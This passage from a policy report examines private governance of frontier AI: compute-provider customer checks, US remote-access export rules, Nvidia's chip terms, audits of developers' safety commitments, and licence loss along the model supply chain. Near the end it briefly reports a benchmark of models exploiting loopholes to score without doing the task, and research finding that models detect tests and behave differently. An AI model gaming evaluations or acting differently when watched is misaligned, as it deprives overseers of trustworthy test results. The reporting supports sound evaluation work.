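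The practical loss is small for now, because a national regulator couldn't use the mathematical proofs or the certificates either. Nobody has yet built them into a commercial service at this scale. Chip attestation is closer to being usable, since Google already sells it for some kinds of computing, but by May 2026 Google had not added it to the service through which customers use its AI models.

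### What cloud companies do now

Large and small providers collect similar information about their customers. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and of the specialists CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and FluidStack. Providers typically hold names, addresses, payment details and login locations, and may hold identity documents. But verifying a name is much harder than collecting it. The proposal calls for checks closer to those a bank runs on its riskiest clients, which can include commissioning a report on who ultimately owns the company.

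Companies monitor customers much more closely when they host a model than when they only rent out chips. Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models through its cloud, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy. It also scans images that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's usage policy sets out steps from slowing a customer's access to suspending and then ending it. These private rules are stricter than any that providers apply to training, where the customer is a developer with secrets to protect.

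Cloud companies sometimes refuse an important customer. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft was enforcing its own ban on mass surveillance of civilians, and it said it had examined its business records without looking at the customer's data. So a provider can enforce its terms without reading what it stores, but in this case Microsoft acted only after journalists had reported what the customer was doing.

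Renting chips to Chinese companies is a better test of whether providers show restraint when the law does not require it. From 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A provider that wanted to follow the purpose of the restrictions could have refused to rent to these companies.

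Several compute providers have reportedly given Chinese companies access to advanced chips. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* relays reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle, and that Chinese companies had used restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds since at least 2023. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia in a deal worth around $100 million. According to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

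This evidence is limited because providers that turned such customers away would not have made the news, and because a company might have seen nothing wrong with a lawful rental. Its staff might be more willing to support a rule against helping someone build a weapon. Still, both large and small providers did business that the government clearly opposed but had not outlawed.

### Customer checks through export law

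The US government first tried to require customer checks directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the checks to American developers of frontier models, since they too could produce a dangerous model. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule. Its executive order on AI, which had called for the training reports, has since been revoked.

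Customer checks have returned through export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets exporters obtain certain chip licences only if the recipient screens its own customers for unauthorised remote users. Applicants must also list remote users based in China, Russia or any of six other places, or with parent companies there.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, followed with a broader rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it as the first to extend advanced-computing controls from hardware shipments to computing power supplied remotely through foreign data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters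 or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

Suppliers can't avoid the US licence rule by not asking who a foreign data centre's customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that suppliers must ask whether those customers fall under the restrictions. If the data centre's operator won't answer, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign. In effect, the government enforces the rule through private know-your-customer checks and penalises companies that skip them.

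The threshold is far below the computing power used in a frontier training run. It equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 B200s on the same measure. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule also adds together the computing power of linked data centres that share a workload. If a restricted company split the 97-day run over five foreign providers, each provider's 6,000 H100s would be eight times the threshold even without being combined.

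Compliance with this rule depends on who owns the customer, so an American or European developer could rent 30,000 chips and skip every safety test without breaching it.

Its legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that supplying computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered such rentals. BIS (2026) guidance dated 31 May told genuine data-centre operators they need not stop what they were doing, but the November rule gives those already serving restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence.

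The Remote Access Security Act would settle the matter. It passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but had not passed the Senate by mid-November. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which also contains provisions on remote access, to the annual defence bill. The defence bill has become law every year for half a century.

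### Nvidia's rules and the threat behind them

While Congress considered these bills, Nvidia began to set rules for the companies that buy its chips. It told customers that it would not sell to any company that rents more than half of its chips to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It also warned them that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both buyer and seller to legal action.

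Nvidia's limit is much looser than the government's. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to a Chinese company and stay within Nvidia's limit, while the November rule requires a licence for more than about 750. Nvidia seems to be trying to manage legal risk without losing many sales.

Chip tracking shows the effect of a threat more clearly. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to reveal diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

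Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him something different in private. He said their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Within weeks, it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location for US government audits. Eastland reports that, in the same week, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the defence package.

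This sequence fits the shadow of hierarchy well. Nvidia had the technology to track chips and made tracking compulsory for some customers when a law was close. Senators were also questioning Nvidia's chief executive about smuggled chips, and he had briefly resigned over a scandal involving a customer under investigation for breaking export law. Nearly all of these pressures came from the state, so they offer little support for the view that Nvidia would have acted without state pressure.

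Location tracking would also not solve the rental problem, because a customer in another country can use a chip over the internet while the chip stays where its licence requires.

### Owners, rivals and machines out of reach

Many frontier developers have no independent compute provider, because they own their data centres or have sold a stake to their provider, as Anthropic has to Amazon and Google. If a developer owns the 30,000 chips in the earlier example, there is no invoice to check. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with shared interests have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. As remedies, they suggest inspections by a regulator, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that keep providers and developers sufficiently separate. Apart from some whistleblower schemes, these would be hard to set up without a government.

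An independent provider has a different reason to accept the developer, which is revenue. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, a provider that turned the developer away over a missing safety test would lose about $140 million from the 97-day run. If a rival with laxer terms took the job, the model would exist anyway and the refusal would have no safety benefit. Refusal works only if most of the providers with enough chips refuse together, or if a company further up the supply chain makes them.

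Nvidia is the obvious company to enforce private rules on frontier AI developers, but a rule that it alone enforces will reach fewer and fewer of them. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that put Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025, as developers turn to their own chips and to competing suppliers.

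Strict terms in one country can also push customers to providers in another. Heim and colleagues propose that governments sell advanced chips only to countries that oversee their own compute providers. The November rule goes partway by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempts chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But foreign governments may resist rules that make their companies report to the US government, and European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sharing personal data with the United States.

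None of these checks apply to published models that people run on their own machines, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Beyond Training* adds that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by using more computing power for each answer. A capability that would take 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another. A developer could train the smaller model in 97 days on 300 H100s, fewer than half the number that would trigger the November export rule.

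## Audits of AI developers' voluntary commitments

A compute provider can rarely tell whether a developer has run the safety tests it promised. Outsiders mostly have to rely on documents that developers publish, which several groups of researchers now score. The scores measure how much evidence a company has published that it keeps its promises. They can differ from the company's actual conduct, because it may keep a promise without publishing evidence or ignore a promise it has published.

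### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Among other things, the companies promised to look for dangerous behaviour by attacking their own models (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated sound and images.

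Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which produced 480 scores. The promise about model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

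Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. This is only moderate agreement, because two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the remaining scores. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as the one to protect children. Meta earned the point for that promise by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

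The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical advice on meeting such commitments, which may have helped. But its members include the best-known AI developers, which already had more staff and public attention.

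Scores varied even more between promises than between most companies:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

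The top figure is misleading because eight of the companies received full marks even though they made no models that produce sound or images. This added 13 percentage points to each of those companies' overall scores. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The study's abstract reports an average score of 17% for the security of model weights, with eleven companies scoring zero. The detailed table gives one of those eleven, Palantir, full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies on zero. Weight security has the lowest average in either case.

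Companies also did better on the easy parts of a promise. All sixteen had joined a forum for sharing information about AI safety, since they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the government nonpublic information.

Some companies assessed themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but they gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. More usefully, Anthropic published a page that lists each of its commitments and what it has done about them.

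A government requested these promises, so the results don't test how private rules work without a state. Even though the companies made the promises to the White House, they could provide evidence for only about half of what they had promised to do.

### Transparency rose, then fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers collected the information for the other six. Because the index is annual, it can show whether companies' scores last.

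The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

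The rise in 2024 is good evidence that outsiders without legal power can get companies to disclose more. The researchers asked companies to write reports for the index, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The fall is harder to interpret because, as *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) explains, the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies that scored badly. But companies that faced the same new questions had very different results. Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had published a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise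 transparency, since the industry as a whole has no strong incentive either way.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A good safety framework links a warning sign to a response. For instance, if a model can give substantial help with a cyberattack, the company must have safeguards of a stated strength before it continues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes features that published frameworks share, such as plans for when to test models and for internal and external oversight, but does not score the frameworks.

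*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scores the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives less credit for a promise to "consider" an action than for a promise to take it.

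Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. The Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. Companies in a young industry would probably do badly against standards taken from nuclear power, so comparing them with one another is fairer. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that adopted the best existing provisions would score 75%, while the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Neither measure depends on new science, so technical uncertainty is a weak reason for omitting either.

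Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms, which makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a company has exceeded its own risk limit. Several also judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without any company violating its commitments.

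Some companies weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly explaining why. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. At least six other companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral, had not done so.

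SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what their frameworks contain. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence, gathered up to 3 June 2026, came from public documents, news reports, tests of models and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.

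The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded seven of the same companies a year earlier:

| Company | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Framework grade, 2025 | Framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | D+ | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
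| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | – | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | F |

The seven companies' average score rose only from 1.40 to 1.47, and changes to the indicators and the panel could explain part of that increase. Anthropic received the highest grade both times, a C+.

The framework grades rose for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the experts found that all four had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. A framework can therefore become more detailed and earn a better grade while losing the promise that would restrict its developer most.

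No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that people might be unable to control. None had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after staff had used the model broadly for a period.

Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, complicate the link between private rules and good practice. Neither has a published safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributes their grades largely to Chinese regulation. The winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already noted that binding rules on content labels and incident reports gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. Chinese law therefore covered some of what Western companies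 left to voluntary rules, though neither Chinese company scored above a D-.

The grades also reflect the graders' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share this concern. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures the company's politics more than its conduct. A stricter panel should affect the level of the grades more than the companies' ranking, but the ranking also changes with the method. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the institute placed it well below.

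Mistral objected to its failing grade, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The first objection is fair for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model. But it does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since Meta and Nvidia have also released open models and both have one.

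Four of the nine companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not return the institute's survey, although xAI had answered earlier ones. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that participation had grown from almost nothing. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the other five companies did answer.

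### Promises that pay

European paper mills kept their recycling agreement because they wanted the waste paper, while PVC makers needed outside pressure. If AI developers behave similarly, they will probably keep the promises that help their business and neglect the rest.

Of the sixteen companies scored on their White House commitments, all reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Both duties belong to the same commitment and require the same kind of effort, since both involve publishing test results. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on capabilities to market forces, because a company has to tell buyers what a model does in order to sell it.

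In the transparency index, the top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more documentation than the public does. This supports the idea of a "shadow of the market", but only weakly for frontier AI, because none of the three trains the most capable models. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored in the middle group. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, where disclosure could help a competitor or a copyright holder preparing a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of these areas.

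Developers' retreat from their promises to pause fits the same pattern. A developer that pauses could lose its lead, whereas adding detail to a framework takes some staff time.

The audit measures only public evidence, so the low score for protecting model weights may not mean that developers are breaking their promise. A developer has an excellent commercial reason to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product, but a developer with good security also has a reason not to describe that security in public.

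Overall, companies appear to comply more with commitments that benefit them commercially. But none of these audits tests this directly, and it is easy to find a commercial motive for a result after seeing it. In a better test, independent judges would rate the commercial value of each commitment before anyone scored the companies' compliance.

### Whether developers have the authority to decide

A developer could keep every promise and still face the objection that nobody authorised it to decide how much risk the public should bear. Rost (2026) examined this problem in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rating six ways of governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six standards from political theory. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments did worst, with ratings of failing on four standards and strained on the other two.

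Rost also found that voluntary commitments met none of his three conditions for accountability, which are that outsiders can see what a company does, that a competent body can make the company justify it, and that this body can impose consequences. When Anthropic changed its safety policy in May 2025 in ways that observers thought weakened it, no outside body could demand an explanation or penalise the company.

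Developers' voluntary commitments fit poorly with subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them effectively. Developers choose the scope of their own policies and apply them identically in every country, whatever the people or governments there prefer. A country that wanted stricter limits on a model's medical advice, for example, would have no say in a policy written in San Francisco.

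Public arrangements did better, though not always by much. Rost rated the EU's AI Act strained on accountability and adequate on subsidiarity. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with developers' permission, was adequate on both but failed on the power to correct a dangerous system, because it cannot compel a developer to do anything. The US medical device regulator was strong on accountability.

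One person made these ratings using standards he developed, and he presents the patterns he found as hypotheses. His verdict on accountability also seems slightly too harsh for developers covered by California's SB 53. As Stelling and colleagues note, that law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. So a state can impose consequences on some developers for breaking promises they wrote themselves.

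### What published evidence leaves open

A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing, that it acted but didn't disclose it, or that the researchers missed a document. High scores are uncertain too, because the Future of Life Institute cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. Auditors with access to a company's staff and systems could resolve some of this uncertainty, and the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that the signatories of the September 2026 accord promised independent external assessments.

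Even a perfect record of a company's conduct would not show whether its promise had changed what it did. A company that was already red-teaming its models before July 2023 gets the same point as one that started because of the White House commitments. King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's programme with non-members over ten years, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only once. To estimate the effect of signing, researchers would need to use the same indicators to score signatories as of early 2023 and similar companies that never signed. As an easier improvement, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

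The promised measures may also do little to reduce risk. Under SaferAI's criteria, a framework earns credit for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its model can guide a complete novice through every step of making a pathogen. The promise is clear and would earn credit, but the model might be dangerous much earlier, when it could help a biology student past the two hardest steps.

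Testing models directly comes closer to measuring the risk. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan has launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes, so a single grade for the whole company would hide differences between its models.

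Such tests still miss models that developers use only internally. They can also mislead, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Rost cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80% accuracy.

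## How usage rules fare as models pass down the supply chain

A developer's usage policy binds whoever accepts it, but many people who use a model never deal with its developer. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of an image model on condition that nobody uses it to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. A hosting platform lists the model, a hobbyist fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), and a start-up builds the hobbyist's version into a photo-editing app. The rule reaches the app's users only if all three pass it on, and even then it doesn't protect the people in the pictures unless someone enforces it.

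### What developers forbid

Developers start from very different rules. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) listed every use that 30 developers' policies prohibited as of April 2024. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 prohibitions on the list, and Writer's contained 14. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies and harm to children in 21, but only seven policies named weapons. Klyman treated prohibitions as the same only if their wording was nearly identical, so a policy that banned all illegal activity could cover weapons without being counted among the seven.

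An application that uses models from three developers therefore has to follow three different sets of usage rules. These rules may also change before they reach the application, because developers sign separate contracts with the cloud companies that distribute their models, and it is unclear how far those contracts alter the rules. Developers rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. Klyman adds that very strict enforcement can shut out researchers and block beneficial uses.

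China went further than the EU or the United States in making companies enforce usage rules. Under measures adopted in 2023, Chinese providers must act against users who break the law, for example by warning them or suspending their service. The EU's AI Act and the White House commitments covered only the disclosure of usage rules.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that models under licences allowing any use account for a shrinking share of Hugging Face downloads, and that most of the lost share has gone to models whose licences include usage policies. As usage rules become more common, it matters more whether people further down the chain pass them on.

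### A few companies at the centre

A rule needs only a few enforcers if a handful of companies supply everyone else. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how concentrated the industry is. They searched Google for news about 36 major model providers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Their map contains about 9,700 organisations and other actors. Of 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, four had sources that were unavailable or could not be checked, and one had the wrong status.

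The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80% of the ties. To compare parts of the industry, Cen and colleagues calculated how many equally connected companies would produce the same concentration (one divided by the sum of the companies' squared shares of the ties). The result was about 18 for chips and computing power, where the map included 740 companies, and about 28 for models, where it included 1,204.

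The map also shows which companies connect otherwise separate groups. In chips and computing power, Nvidia had ties to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, and AMD was second with 48. OpenAI led in models with 213, followed by Google with 177 and Anthropic with 168. Hugging Face had 56.

These figures count reported relationships, not sales, and searching for 36 names will make those 36 look central. The map also omits private deals and most sources that are not in English. It is a reasonable guide to which companies could act as gatekeepers, but does not reliably show how much power each one has.

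Some of its entries show how far down the chain a rule may have to reach. According to one, ByteDance gets OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI would then depend at least partly on Microsoft to notice if ByteDance broke OpenAI's terms. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data, so they have had plenty of time to agree on rules. The start-up in the earlier example, however, may never have spoken to the hobbyist whose model it uses.

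### Where the terms drop out

The rule in that example could disappear as soon as the hobbyist uploads the new version. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of models, one derived from the other, and found that the licence had changed in 15% of the pairs.

Most changes replaced restrictive or commercial licences with looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans sexually explicit content and requires anyone who shares a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. When people changed this licence, they most often replaced it with Apache-2.0 or MIT, permissive licences with neither condition.

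The 15% rate is substantial given that many of the original models had no usage restrictions to lose. Permissive licences made up more than 60% of all those reported on the platform. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness among developers and in the market outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain part of the change, since developers who let software write a model's description may not have thought about the licence either. Descriptions of derived models are about half as long as those of the originals, and roughly 30% contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

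Far more usage rules disappear at the next step, from model to application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for the names of 9,112 popular models in code on GitHub, a site where programmers publish software. They then analysed the code to confirm that each program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They compared the licences of the remaining 136,375 projects with those of the models, and the models' licences with those of their training datasets.

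| Type of licence | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive (allows almost any use) | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (adaptations must carry the same terms) | – | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licence (often restricts uses) | – | 0.4% |

Only 0.4% of applications kept the type of licence developers use to restrict what people do with their models. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that 35.5% of the links between models and applications violate the model's licence.

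That second figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. The violation rate is 3.2% under compatibility rules from the European Commission and 1.1% under rules from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these older rules miss a common requirement in machine-learning licences that applications include the original terms even if their own code has a different licence. Of the 128,568 violations they found, 109,214 involve a machine-learning licence followed by a permissive one. Without those cases, the rate would be about 5%.

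Many of the disputed cases may be less serious than the word "violation" implies. A program that downloads a model from Hugging Face each time it runs doesn't necessarily distribute a copy, and its user may still receive the model under the original licence. The programmer's permissive licence might then cover only their own code. But a user who reads only the application's licence would not know that the model came with restrictions.

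In 86.4% of the conflicts at this stage, the programmer could have solved the problem by choosing a different licence. This suggests that many had no strong reason to break the terms. Jewitt and colleagues suspect the causes were convenience, platforms' default settings and poor knowledge of licensing.

Even the simplest conditions often get lost. A permissive licence lets people do nearly anything with a model as long as they pass on the licence text and a copyright notice. A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels did not include the licence text. Among applications built on models that did come with complete documents, only 5.75% preserved the model's notice.

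Only about 130 of the models had complete documents, so this last figure comes from a small sample. Programmers were much more careful with their own code, for which 74% of the applications met both requirements. They might also take more care over a ban on fake sexual images than over a copyright notice, since leaving out a notice harms few people. But they can't follow a ban they never see, and most of them evidently don't check what came with the model.

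Even if everyone in the example copied the rule faithfully, it would do little to stop a user who runs the model on a private computer. The developer would have to identify the user before suing for breach of the licence. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and that people had adapted many open models specifically for harmful uses or to disable safeguards.

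Jewitt and colleagues found in 2025 that 81.5% of GitHub projects using models hosted on the model developer's own servers had permissive licences, a share similar to that for projects using open models. Losing the model's terms matters less when the model is hosted, because its developer can still cut off the application's access. So a clause that one company can enforce through its terms of service may be almost unenforceable in another company's open-model licence.

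### Whose job it is

People who build AI products often think preventing misuse is someone else's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers generally acknowledged that AI could cause harm but expected someone earlier or later in the chain to deal with it.

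One person who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to produce gun barrels. He said he did not know how to stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun." Another had assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software and thought the client who eventually deployed the service should handle any bias. A technical lead closer to the users, at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry, was glad that programme managers dealt with customers so that he didn't have to.

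His company did check its customers, and its staff had met most of them in person. He expected this to end as the company grew, because it "doesn't scale." Someone working on an open-source framework said that he knew his current clients but couldn't keep track of 10,000. Private checks may therefore weaken just as a product becomes popular enough to do widespread harm.

The interviews are more useful for explaining this attitude than for measuring how common it is. Widder and Nafus found some participants through existing contacts, only one participant was a woman, and all the interviews took place before ChatGPT made misuse of AI a familiar topic. More recent evidence is scarce. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, notes that supply chains had received relatively little attention in the literature.

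Outside experts put most of the responsibility at the top of the chain, where the engineers in the interviews felt it least. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and their median rating for developers of general-purpose models was "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. Users received at most a "moderate" rating, while governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high as the developers.

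Companies at the bottom of the supply chain may also lack the knowledge to take over. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses an AI system may be unaware of its risks: suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers don't realise they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when their products interact. Better usage policies could help with the first problem by requiring suppliers to share information, but they can't do much about the third, because no supplier sees the whole system before it is in use.

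People harmed by a model are in the weakest position. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The photo-editing app can halt the harm by closing an abusive user's account, but a woman whose picture is already circulating also needs someone to remove the copies and perhaps pay her damages. She has no contract with the app, the hobbyist or the developer, so she would probably have to rely on the law to get compensation.

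Widder and Nafus also heard of companies that did take responsibility. One company's executives cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns. Another ended a contract after press reports that the customer had used the company's software unethically. An engineer there explained that a bad public image cuts into profits. At a third, a team that disliked a project to track the movements of garment workers kept giving it low priority until the client withdrew.

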